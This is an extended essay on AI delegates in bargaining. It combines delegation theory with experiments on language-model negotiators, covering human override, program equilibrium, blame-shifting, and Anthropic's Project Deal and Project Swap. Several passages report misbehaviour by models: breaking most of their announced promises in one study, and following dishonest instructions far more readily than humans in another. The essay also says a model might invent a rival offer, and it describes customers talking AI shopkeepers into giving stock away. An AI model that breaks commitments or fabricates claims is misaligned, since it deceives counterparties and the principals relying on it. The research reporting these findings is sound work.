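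The other side may not check a delegate's instructions even when reliable evidence of them is available. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to check, and if nobody checks, the leader has no reason to keep to the commitment. Checking an AI delegate would involve reading its prompt and testing the model, which takes time and money.

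### Changing the contract afterwards

Suppose the proposer can see the tough contract but makes a low offer anyway. If the delegate rejects it, the responder and the delegate have nothing to share, whereas if the delegate accepts, the responder gains 1 and can give the delegate part of it. Both are therefore better off cancelling the contract and accepting the offer. A proposer who foresees this will make the low offer despite the contract.

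Renegotiation means changing a delegate's pay or instructions after the other side has responded to them. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain why it is so damaging to strategic delegation. Strategic delegation works by having the delegate do something, in some situation, that the principal would not want once that situation arose. If the situation does arise, the principal and delegate both gain from a new contract. If they can change the contract freely at any moment, the delegate always ends up acting as the principal would.

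The commitment can survive if renegotiation is costly or takes time. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, rescuing a low offer is worth only 1, so a renegotiation that costs 1 or more isn't worthwhile. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) studies a seller whose intermediary can interrupt the talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own contract. The time this takes preserves part of the commitment, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough.

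Another obstacle is that the principal may not know what the delegate was offered. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, a low offer is worth 1 to the responder's side and a high offer is worth 2. The delegate keeps whatever the deal brings in, but pays the principal 2 after accepting an offer or 0.5 after rejecting one. The principal can see whether the delegate accepted, but not what the offer was. After a low offer, the delegate loses 1 by accepting and only 0.5 by rejecting, so it rejects.

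At this point, the principal and the delegate would still both gain from a new contract in which the delegate accepts the low offer and pays the principal 0.7. But a delegate who had received a high offer would also want to claim that it was low, pay 0.7 and keep 1.3. If the principal assumes that any request for a new contract follows a high offer, it will insist on the full 2. The original contract then stays in force, and a proposer who understands this makes the high offer.

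This protection fails if the delegate can propose terms that benefit the principal whatever has happened. Gerratana and Koçkesen show this with a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different venues. Meeting at either venue is worth 2 to the person who prefers it and 1 to the other, and failing to meet is worth nothing. The rival chooses a venue first, and the principal wants a delegate who will insist on the principal's favourite. To make the delegate insist, the contract must require it to pay the principal 2 for going there and at least 3 for going elsewhere. If the rival goes to its own favourite, an obedient delegate misses the meeting and loses 2. But the delegate can instead offer to pay the principal 2.5 wherever it goes. The principal expected 2, so it can accept without knowing where the rival is. The delegate then goes to the rival's venue, where the meeting is worth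 1, and loses only 1.5.

Earlier models relied on other kinds of private information. In Dewatripont's (1988) model, a firm signs a visible wage contract with its union to keep a competitor out of the market. After the competitor has decided whether to enter, the union can propose new terms, but by then the firm has learned something about its situation that the union doesn't know. This makes it harder to agree on a change, so the original contract may deter entry. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) let a principal announce a contract publicly and then change it in secret, before the delegate learns something relevant to the payoffs. They found that the announcement can still have value, depending partly on whether a tougher move by one side makes the other back down or become tougher too.

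### When a human can override the delegate

An AI delegate usually works under a person who can correct or stop it. Such an override is a particularly easy form of renegotiation, because the principal can change the prompt almost instantly, whereas a human delegate has to agree to new terms. A careful principal will also read the delegate's messages, which removes the ignorance that kept Gerratana and Koçkesen's contract in force.

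Suppose the seller in the earlier example has told its AI delegate to refuse any price below 60. A buyer who knows that the seller can override the delegate offers 50 and waits. The seller must choose between 50 and keeping an asset worth nothing to it, so it overrides the delegate and accepts.

The same problem weakens threats. In the threat game, the defender might tell its delegate to punish every crossing. Once the challenger has crossed, punishing it would lower the defender's payoff from −20 to −50, so the defender will call off the punishment if it can. If it does so in time with probability m, a challenger that crosses is punished with probability 1 − m. The challenger stays back only if that probability is above one third, so the threat fails to deter if the override works more than two thirds of the time.

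The override that makes the delegate safe to use also weakens its commitments. A principal might say it will step in only to correct mistakes, but the other side has no reason to believe this when stepping in would also save the principal money. Governments face the same conflict between safety and commitment over automated nuclear launch.

Weaker commitments sometimes help. The two delegates with limits of 60 and 40 could not make a deal, but owners who can step in can still agree on 50.

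The effect of an override also depends on what it allows. The power to halt the talks doesn't weaken a minimum price, since halting them means there is no sale. A seller could keep this power and give up the power to accept less, perhaps by leaving that decision to a board that won't meet for a month, as in Schelling's example of the house buyer. The defender can't divide its powers this way, because punishing the challenger requires an action, and anyone who can halt the delegate can prevent it. The principal can likewise undermine a promise to pay by halting the delegate before it pays.

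### Programs that read each other

An AI delegate could make stronger commitments if a rival could read its instructions and be sure they would not change. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied an idealised case in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

Suppose the two firms from the quantity game will meet only once, and each can produce either 7.5 or 10 units. If both produce 7.5, each earns 112.5, and if both produce 10, each earns 100. If they choose differently, the firm that produces 10 earns 125 and the other earns 93.75. Each firm earns more by producing 10 whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

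Now suppose both firms submit the following program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, produce 7.5. Otherwise, produce 10." The two texts match, so each firm produces 7.5 and earns 112.5. If one firm submits anything else, its rival produces 10 and it can earn at most 100, so neither gains by changing its program. They cooperate in a single meeting, without trust or a court to enforce the agreement. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent.

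The matching rule is fragile, since a single extra space in one of the programs would make both firms produce 10. A more tolerant program would predict how the other program will act. But if the other program were doing the same, neither would ever finish.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) avoids this circle. In its model, each player chooses from a fixed list of commitment devices, and each device specifies in advance how to act against every device the opponent might choose. The paper proves that, in any two-player game, a suitable list can support every achievable outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure for themselves. This holds even though either player may decline to use a device. An earlier version, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, treats a delegate with irreversible instructions as one example of a commitment device.

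These theorems allow bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the sale of the asset, any price between 0 and 100 can be an equilibrium. The seller's program might sell only at 90, while the buyer's program pays 90 to exactly that program and nothing to any other. Another pair of programs could produce a price of 10 in the same way. Being able to read each other's programs lets the two sides rely on an agreement, but they still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

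### Checking a machine's instructions

Tennenholtz's programs can be a few lines long, and each program's output is the player's final decision. An AI delegate built on a large language model is far harder to check.

A rival first has to establish which model and prompt are running, since a principal could show it one prompt and use another. Secure hardware can help by signing a record of the files it has loaded, though the rival then has to trust the hardware's maker. A digital fingerprint of the model also lets the rival confirm, without receiving a copy, that the model is the same as last time. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed, which is little help in predicting how the model will behave.

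A genuine prompt might also contain only some of the delegate's instructions. The principal could send the delegate a message during the talks, or put a lower minimum price in a document that the delegate will look up. The principal could also keep the right to sign any deal itself, so that the delegate's limits wouldn't bind it. Safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to delegates' instructions certain to leave no principal worse off, face the same difficulty if they depend on the other side believing that the instructions have changed.

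Finally, a known prompt doesn't fully determine what the model will do. Nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights the way one reads a short program, and models usually choose their words partly at random. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave each of nine language models about 750 scenarios, presenting each scenario five times in the same words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same choice all five times in 93 per cent of the scenarios, GPT-5 in 61 per cent, and Qwen3-30B in 22 per cent.

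A threat can still work despite this variation. If a delegate punishes 60 per cent of the time, that rate is still well above the challenger's one-third threshold. But the challenger has to know roughly what the rate is. If the delegate runs on a commercial model, the challenger can buy access to the same model and test it thousands of times, which would be impossible with a human negotiator. The tests are informative only if the challenger also has the right prompt.

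### Public promises

A delegate that cannot prove its instructions can still announce what it will do. Shi and colleagues tested how far language models keep to such announcements when breaking them carries no penalty. The nine models, which newer ones have since replaced, played six well-known games in groups of three to five. In each scenario, a model read the rules, the action it had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements, then chose its real action in private. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same temptations. They counted the most common of a model's five answers to each scenario as its choice.

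Overall, the models broke 56.6 per cent of the promises. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 68.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 56.6 per cent and GPT-5 broke 63.9 per cent. Group size made little difference.

On average, models broke their promises 72.9 per cent of the time when they could profit without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when their profit would make the group worse off. The gains and losses are calculated assuming that everyone else keeps their promises, so some breaches counted as harmless are riskier than they look. In one game, each player gets 0 for volunteering, 1 for leaving it to someone else, and −5 if nobody volunteers. If two players have promised to volunteer, either can back out without harming the group, but if both do, everyone loses 5.

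In another game, each player has 5 tokens and can put some of them into a common pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. In a group of three, a player gets back only half of each token contributed. GPT-5 broke its promise in 83 per cent of the scenarios in this game. A player who never contributes would break promises at the same rate, because one in six of the assigned promises was to contribute nothing. Qwen3-30B kept every promise here.

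The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of this reasoning showed little or no sign that the model recognised there was a promise to break. The models seem mostly to have worked out the most profitable action and taken it. Written reasoning may leave out part of what led to a choice, so it is weaker evidence than the choices themselves.

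The prompt told each model to maximise its payout and attached no value to keeping its word. Game theory predicts that a player with that objective will break a non-binding promise. The experiment therefore shows that most of these models came to the task without a strong habit of keeping promises, but it does not show how they would behave if told to keep them. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they had made themselves. They might do so less often, though, because a model choosing its own promise could promise to contribute nothing and then keep its word.

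A rival that doubts a delegate's promise can ask the principal for a deposit, which the principal loses if the delegate breaks the promise. In the token game with three players, a player gains half a token by holding back a promised token. If the principal lost more than half a token for each one held back, a delegate that maximises its principal's payout would do better to keep the promise, and the rival would not need to see the delegate's prompt.

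## Do people demand more when someone else negotiates for them?

Theories of strategic delegation assume that a principal wants the same deal whether or not someone else does the negotiating. In these theories, a seller may tell a delegate to refuse anything below 60, but only because this raises the price. Experiments with people cast doubt on the assumption, because some principals take more when they don't have to face the other side. The other side may then blame the delegate.

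### Bargaining through human delegates

Two people who haggle face to face in a laboratory usually reach a deal if one is possible, but real negotiations often break down. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) suspected that this happens because real negotiators usually act for someone else. In their experiment, buyers and sellers didn't know each other's valuations, and a principal could set a price limit for a delegate before the bargaining began. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), which builds on this work, reports that 6 per cent of talks failed face to face and about 15 per cent failed when the principal had one chance to instruct a delegate.

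Theory predicts some of these failures, since a seller who doesn't know the buyer's valuation can do best by setting a minimum price that some buyers won't pay. Price limits were also the main cause of failure in the laboratory. Surprisingly, talks broke down about as often whether the delegates earned a commission or a fixed fee. Principals made up for the fixed fee by setting tighter limits. An AI delegate that earns nothing is in much the same position as a fixed-fee delegate, so its principal may also set a tight limit and lose deals as a result.

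Principals don't always use delegates as they should in theory. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. In theory, both owners should add the bonus, but they rarely did. Omitting it was sensible, because managers with unequal contracts did not choose the predicted outputs. In the earlier example, if firm 2 kept producing 10 units despite firm 1's bonus, firm 1 would earn only 75, less than the 100 it earns with no bonus.

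In the ultimatum game, there is no haggling: a proposer makes a single offer that the responder can only accept or reject, as in Koçkesen and Ok's example. Responders often reject offers below 20 per cent of the sum being divided, and about half of proposers offer an even split. Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers with a delegate ended up with a larger share, whether using the delegate was compulsory or optional. Commitment can't explain this, because the proposer's offer is already final and further commitment would gain them nothing.

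This is partly because responders became more willing to accept unfair offers. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) suggests that one reason may be that rejecting an offer would also have cost the delegate a payment. An AI delegate has no payment to lose, so if this explanation is right, people will reject a greedy offer more readily from an AI delegate than from a human one.

Delegation can also make offers more generous. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had principals hire delegates from a competitive market, and offers were significantly higher than when principals made their own. They conclude that the effect of delegation can depend on the responder's power to reject an offer and on the terms of the delegate's contract.

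The closest human parallel to an AI delegate comes from *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, where the delegate had no stake in the result. Some proposers fixed the delegate's offer, others stated a wish, and others set a maximum or a minimum. The fixed offers averaged about 5.1 out of 10 and the wishes between 4.8 and 5.1, so having a delegate did not seem to make proposers greedier. The lowest offers that responders would accept were also similar in every version.

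These delegates moved their offers towards what the proposer said they wanted, although they were free to ignore it. They also treated a limit like a wish, as long as it left them room to choose. A delegate who could offer at most 6 behaved much like one whose proposer had said they would like to offer 6. A seller who tells such a delegate to refuse anything below 60 may therefore get a delegate who aims for 60.

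### Finding someone willing to be selfish

In the dictator game, one person decides how much money to share with another, who has no say. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had principals play repeatedly, either deciding for themselves or hiring delegates to decide. Recipients got significantly less when delegates decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

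The delegates earned a fixed fee each time a principal hired them, so the amount they shared did not directly affect their pay. In the first five rounds, delegates shared about as much as principals who decided for themselves. But principals could choose delegates by their past behaviour, and increasingly hired the ones who had kept the most for them.

None of these principals had to ask for anything selfish, because they could hire whoever had brought in the most money. A firm could choose an AI delegate in the same way. If it tries ten systems and keeps the most profitable one, it may never find out how that system treated the people on the other side.

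Delegates can also be ungenerous when they have little to gain from it. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), delegates on a flat wage decided how hard to work and how much money to give to, or take from, a third party. The principals set targets that respected some ethical limits, but on average the delegates took money, and those with more generous personalities gave no more than the others. The terms of the contract were unenforceable but still influenced what the delegates did.

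### Who gets punished

Bartling and Fischbacher measured whom people blame for a delegated decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a principal, a possible delegate and two receivers. The principal could choose between a fair and an unfair split or leave the choice to the delegate. The fair split gave everyone 5 points. The unfair split gave the principal and the delegate 9 points each and the receivers 1 point each. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to 7 points in total from the other three, divided however the receiver liked. In a separate version, the principal could leave the choice to a computerised die, which produced the unfair split 40 per cent of the time.

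| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the principal | Average points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die (no delegate could act) | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Principals who chose the unfair split themselves received 9 points but lost an average of 4.27 to punishment. That left them with 4.73, slightly less than the 4.80 kept by those who chose the fair split, so punishment cancelled out the gain from being unfair in person. When a delegate chose the unfair split, the principal lost only 1.31 on average and kept 7.69. Because 40 per cent of delegates chose it, principals who delegated the decision kept 5.93 on average, more than those who made either choice themselves.

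When the receivers could punish, 56 per cent of principals delegated, compared with 17 per cent when the receivers could not. Without the threat of punishment, 66 per cent chose the unfair split themselves. This suggests that most of those who delegated wanted to escape punishment, since guilt would have given them the same reason to delegate in both versions.

In a version with ten rounds and changing partners, receivers kept punishing the delegates and largely sparing the principals even as they gained experience. The share of principals who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

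Blame can shift even to a delegate who has no fair option. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) gave the delegate a choice between only two unfair splits. Receivers punished the principal less, and the delegate more, than when the principal chose an unfair split directly. The delegate escaped this extra punishment only when all it did was start a random draw.

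However, sending someone only to announce a decision can backfire. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, found that receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily when the spokesperson delivered the bad news and blame could be shifted. They attribute this to how the spokespersons phrased the news.

### What misplaced anger does to deterrence

The challenger in the threat game could send a delegate across the line. In Zurich, principals who delegated lost about 31 per cent as many points as those who chose the unfair split themselves. If the same fraction of the 60-point penalty falls on the challenger, it loses about 18 points. It gains 20 by crossing, so it makes a net gain even if punishment is certain.

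Punishing a human delegate can still deter unfair choices, because the delegate minds being punished. In the Zurich experiment, delegates who chose the unfair split kept 5.04 points on average, barely more than the 4.80 kept by those who chose the fair split, and most chose fairly. Punishing an AI delegate won't deter it unless the AI's objective counts the punishment as a loss or the harm reaches its principal.

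People might blame an AI delegate less than a human one, which would leave more of the blame for the principal. The nearest thing in these experiments to a delegate that can't suffer is a die. Principals who used it lost 2.98 points after an unfair result, more than twice as much as those who used a human delegate, but less than the 4.64 points that principals in the same version lost for choosing the unfair split themselves. The die result gives only a rough idea of how people would respond to an AI delegate, because an AI can give reasons and answer back, which might attract blame. Its principal has also written its instructions, which should make blame harder to shift.

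Punishing someone in anger is also different from planning a threat in advance. A defender who understands the problem can announce that it will punish the principal for any crossing, whoever carries it out. The receivers in Zurich could have used all seven points against the principal, but they had little reason to try to change that principal's later behavior, because most groups played only once and the rest changed partners every round. A government or firm that expects to face the same opponent again has more reason to direct its punishment at the principal, provided it can tell whose delegate it is dealing with.

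### Answering to one's own side

Human delegates also worry about what their own side will think of them. Klimoski and Ash (1974), in *Accountability and negotiation behavior*, studied representatives who had to answer to a group. Such representatives tend to bargain harder and have more trouble settling, since a concession can look like disloyalty.

Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984), in *Accountability to constituents*, showed that the effect of holding representatives accountable to their own side depends on whether they expect future dealings with the other side. Accountability made them more contentious and reduced the two sides' combined gains when they did not expect to work together again, but it increased those gains when they expected to cooperate later. Wanting to please their own side can thus lead representatives either to fight or to look for a better deal.

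An AI delegate has no standing with its own side to protect, so this pressure should not affect it unless training has given it similar habits. Its principal may still feel it. A union leader who has to show members a transcript of the talks has a reason to give the delegate tough instructions and to avoid overriding those instructions in public.

### Giving instructions to a machine

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, found that people made fairer ultimatum offers when they programmed a computer agent in advance than when they made the offers in person. The same was true in the impunity game, where a responder who refuses an offer gives up only their own share, so fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation. People were also less willing to accept unfair offers through an agent,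 so using one doesn't necessarily make it easier to reach a deal with them.

In *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019), the same researchers found that people programmed self-driving cars to act more cooperatively than they acted when driving themselves. They argue that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent and leads people to think about wider goals. One of the 2018 experiments supports the idea that planning ahead matters, since people who decided in advance what they would do became fairer even with no machine involved.

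Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people were less honest when they delegated to a machine. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. Among those who only set the machine a general goal, somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, at most 16 per cent were honest.

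Deciding in advance can't explain both sets of results, because the people who wrote explicit rules also decided in advance, yet they became less honest. The difference between the tasks may explain part of this. An unfair offer takes money from a particular person, while a false die report costs only the experimenters, so planning ahead may make people think about fairness only when a particular person would lose money.

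Moral distance, the feeling that someone or something else did the deed, could explain the drop from 95 to 75 per cent, because a person who writes a rule for misreporting spells out the lie but doesn't tell it. Distance can't easily explain the much larger drop from rules to goals, because a machine made the report in both cases, but people who set goals didn't have to spell out the lie. Participants also didn't consistently request more cheating from machines than from human delegates, which is further evidence that the vagueness of the instructions matters more than the use of a machine.

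Some of the experiments with human delegates fit this explanation. Hamman and colleagues let principals get selfish results without asking for them, and sharing collapsed. The proposers in *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* had to name a figure, and their offers stayed close to an even split. Fershtman and Gneezy's result is harder to explain this way, because their proposers set the delegate's pay for each possible offer and still ended up with more.

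Vague instructions are riskier when the delegate will do things a person would refuse to do. Köbis and colleagues found that the language models they tested, since replaced by newer ones, were far more likely than human delegates to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. In a negotiation, perhaps few sellers would write "tell the buyer that someone else has offered 40" when nobody has, but many would write "get the best price you can", and some models might then invent an offer.

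## How well do AI delegates bargain for the people they represent?

If a seller's AI delegate settles for 40 when it could have had 50, the seller loses 10 and the delegate loses nothing. Several experiments since 2025 have measured how well AI delegates do for the people they represent. In some, models traded people's real belongings on their behalf. In others, researchers worked out beforehand what theory recommends and compared the models' deals with it.

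### A market of delegates

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI delegates traded belongings for 69 of the AI company's employees. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. The company turned the answers into a prompt for each delegate and gave each employee $100 to spend. The delegates then posted listings and made offers on the office messaging system, and nobody could step in once trading began. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

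Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once with the same people and goods, but only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Because the models were assigned at random, the Opus users' better results can't be due to nicer things to sell.

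Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For items that sold in more than one version, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

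The employees with the weaker delegate didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Haiku's deals an average fairness rating of 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Among the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. The survey showed them their results from all four markets, so they could compare them. But each market left them with different goods, and people may care more about getting the right bike than about saving a few dollars on it.

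The principals in Hamman and colleagues' experiment could tell a good result from a bad one, so they could hire the delegates who earned them the most. Anthropic's employees apparently couldn't judge their results this way, at least from one set of trades each. A firm that negotiates thousands of contracts could compare averages, which gives it an advantage over a person selling one bike.

### Stronger models and softer ones

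A stronger model doesn't always bargain better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resells it for 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and newer ones have since replaced them.

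Among OpenAI's models, the stronger model bargained better, as in Project Deal. Against GPT-5.2 as the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9 per cent of the gain from the contract, while the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2 per cent. The split also depended on which company made the model. When the same model played both sides, the buyer kept an average of 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, found very efficient contracts but kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to the other two companies' best models.

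A model that finds good contracts can therefore still give most of the benefit to the other side. Liang and Xu used the same set of prompts for every model, so some of these differences might shrink or reverse with other wording. The differences do show that a delegate is not neutral when its principal doesn't say how to split the gain. Its training gives it a default, which may favour the other side.

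### Does telling a delegate to bargain hard help?

Some of Anthropic's employees asked for a friendly delegate and others for a tough one. One buyer told the delegate to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for a tough delegate got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference of around $1 was not statistically significant. These sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell either, and buyers who asked for a tough delegate didn't pay less.

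The delegates did follow at least some of their instructions. One employee wanted a delegate that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character through every sale. A model could plausibly treat "be aggressive" as a request for a tone of voice too, and write sterner messages while making the same concessions.

However, the market was too small to rule out a useful effect from tough instructions. Anthropic estimates that buyers with tough delegates paid 56 cents more than others. Judging by the p-value it gives, the margin of error is almost $4 either way, so the true effect could be a saving as large as the $2.45 from a better model. People also chose their own instructions, and those who ask for a tough delegate may differ from the rest in what they buy and sell.

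Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested the question with tighter controls. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude about their reading in a five-minute chat, and their delegates then traded the books. The company re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

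The delegates also had only a limited sense of which books their principals preferred. Each person had ranked ten of the books, and the delegate's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because the delegates knew too little about the people they represented, and less because they traded badly. In Project Deal, one delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one the principal already owned, a mistake that better bargaining over the price would not have fixed.

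Other researchers have found that the principal matters a good deal. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) gave people the same model and let them write their own prompts. According to Liang and Xu, the differences between the principals carried over to their delegates and even grew. Vaccaro and colleagues held an open competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then took part in 182,812 negotiations. They too identified the prompt strategy as a central influence on the results, according to Liang and Xu.

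These findings conflict less than they seem to. Imas, Lee and Misra held the model fixed, so any difference in results had to come from the people and their prompts. Anthropic varied the model too, and a gap as wide as the one between Opus and Haiku can outweigh a prompt's effect. The prompts weren't comparable either. The competitors wrote entire strategies to win, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned a preferred style in a short chat that was used to write their agents' prompts.

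How well a delegate bargains probably depends most on what its instructions specify. "Bargain hard" leaves the delegate to decide how low to open and when to give in, and those decisions determine the price. An instruction that fixes some of them can influence the price much more, and Liang and Xu's experiment includes an example.

### Patience as an instruction

In their prompts, Liang and Xu told each delegate how much it would lose by waiting. A patience of 0.9 means that a deal keeps 90 per cent of its value if it comes one round later, and a patience of 0.4 means that it keeps only 40 per cent. The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982) showed why such a number should affect the split. Suppose two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain of 1, and nobody has private information. The first side has a patience of δ₁ and the second a patience of δ₂. Let x be what the first side keeps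 when it proposes, and y what the second side keeps when it proposes. Each will accept an offer that is worth as much as waiting a round to make its own, so

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

Solving these gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the first side keeps 53 per cent. If its patience drops to 0.4, it keeps 16 per cent, because waiting now hurts it more than it hurts the other side.

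In Liang and Xu's main design, the models responded mainly to the number for patience, which accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split. Model strength, the level of demand and who went first accounted for the other 10 per cent.

A human negotiator's patience depends on rent, deadlines and temperament, so the principal can't choose it. An AI delegate loses nothing by waiting, and its patience is whatever the principal writes in the prompt. A seller who needs the money this week can therefore delegate strategically by giving the agent a patience of 0.9. Liang and Xu find that choosing this value well raises the principal's real payoff, though the best value depends on the model and on which side it represents.

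Each delegate in their experiment knew the other's patience for certain, a condition that real sales usually don't meet. A seller who only claims to be patient faces all the difficulties of a secret contract. The buyer's principal can also make its delegate patient by writing 0.9 in the prompt, and then neither side has an advantage. Talks between two patient delegates took 3.39 rounds on average, the longest of any combination.

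An instruction to "bargain hard" is a poor commitment even if the other side can read it, because it tells them little about what the delegate will refuse. A minimum price or a stated level of patience is a better candidate. But a number in a prompt binds the delegate only as far as the model obeys it, and Liang and Xu's weaker models often disobeyed a very simple numerical instruction.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

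All the models in the supply-chain experiment had instructions to reject any contract that would lose money for their own side. The weakest model from each company still produced contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest models.

A delegate might accept such a contract because it puts too much weight on reaching a deal, as if failing to agree were itself a loss, or because it gets the sums wrong. The sums are not trivial. If a buyer with low demand orders 100 units, it can resell only about 40 of them, for 2,400, but the seller spent 3,000 making the 100, so at least one side must lose money whatever the payment is. Liang and Xu report that the ability to work through a problem step by step mattered for reliability, and two of the three weakest models answer without doing so. Bad contracts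 also nearly disappear among stronger models, which suggests that arithmetic errors are the cause, since nothing indicates that strong models put less weight on reaching a deal.

If arithmetic is the cause, giving the delegate a stake would not fix the problem, because a delegate that dreaded losses would still sign a contract it wrongly believed was profitable. Liang and Xu recommend a separate program that checks the profit before the firm commits.

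Customers have talked AI shopkeepers into plainly bad sales. In an early trial called Project Vend, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small business in its office, and employees goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom talked another AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these sales, because a shopkeeper doesn't need to calculate expected demand to know that giving away a PlayStation loses money. These customers were trying to break the system and had plenty of time, whereas the delegates in Project Deal met only other copies of Claude with ordinary shopping lists. A delegate that bargains well with other AI systems may therefore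 do badly against a determined human.

### Do delegates concede too readily?

AI delegates nearly always reach an agreement. In the supply-chain experiment they did so in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain. However, the models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in Liang and Xu's theoretical benchmark, an equilibrium in which each side draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. Discounting for delay at the stated rate reduces the share of the gain the models captured to 66 per cent, compared with 96 per cent in the equilibrium. Real losses would be much smaller wherever a round takes seconds.

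An agreement was always possible in these games, so high agreement rates aren't a fault in themselves, but they don't show whether a delegate would walk away when it should. The seller in Cai and Cont's numerical example does best with a minimum price that makes 39 per cent of negotiations fail. A delegate that reaches agreement 99 per cent of the time might earn that seller much less, yet it would score almost perfectly on a test that counts agreements as successes.

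*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides better evidence of soft bargaining. Five models haggled over cheap groceries and household goods, such as a kilogram of rice. The seller's lowest acceptable price for the rice was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both sides simultaneously named a price, and each sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

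The researchers tested cases where both delegates knew both limits, where only one did, and where each knew only its own limit and the range for the other's. When only one delegate knew both limits, the other captured most of the gain with all five models. The buyer took 58 to 70 per cent when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took 62 to 68 per cent when only the buyer did. Theory predicts the opposite, because a delegate who alone knows both limits can tell exactly how far the other side can go.

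Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opens with an extreme price and the informed side moves towards it. The informed delegate knows a deal is possible and seems to look for it, while the uninformed one doesn't know it is asking for too much.

The figures also show that, when the other side didn't know the principal's limit, delegates got less for the principal if they knew the other side's limit than if they didn't. For example, a seller represented by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 47 per cent of the gain when neither side knew the other's limit, but 29 per cent when only the delegate knew the buyer's. The pattern was the same for every model, and for buyers as well as sellers. A principal who discovers the other side's limit might do better to keep it from the delegate, or to turn it into a firm target price instead of passing it on as background information.

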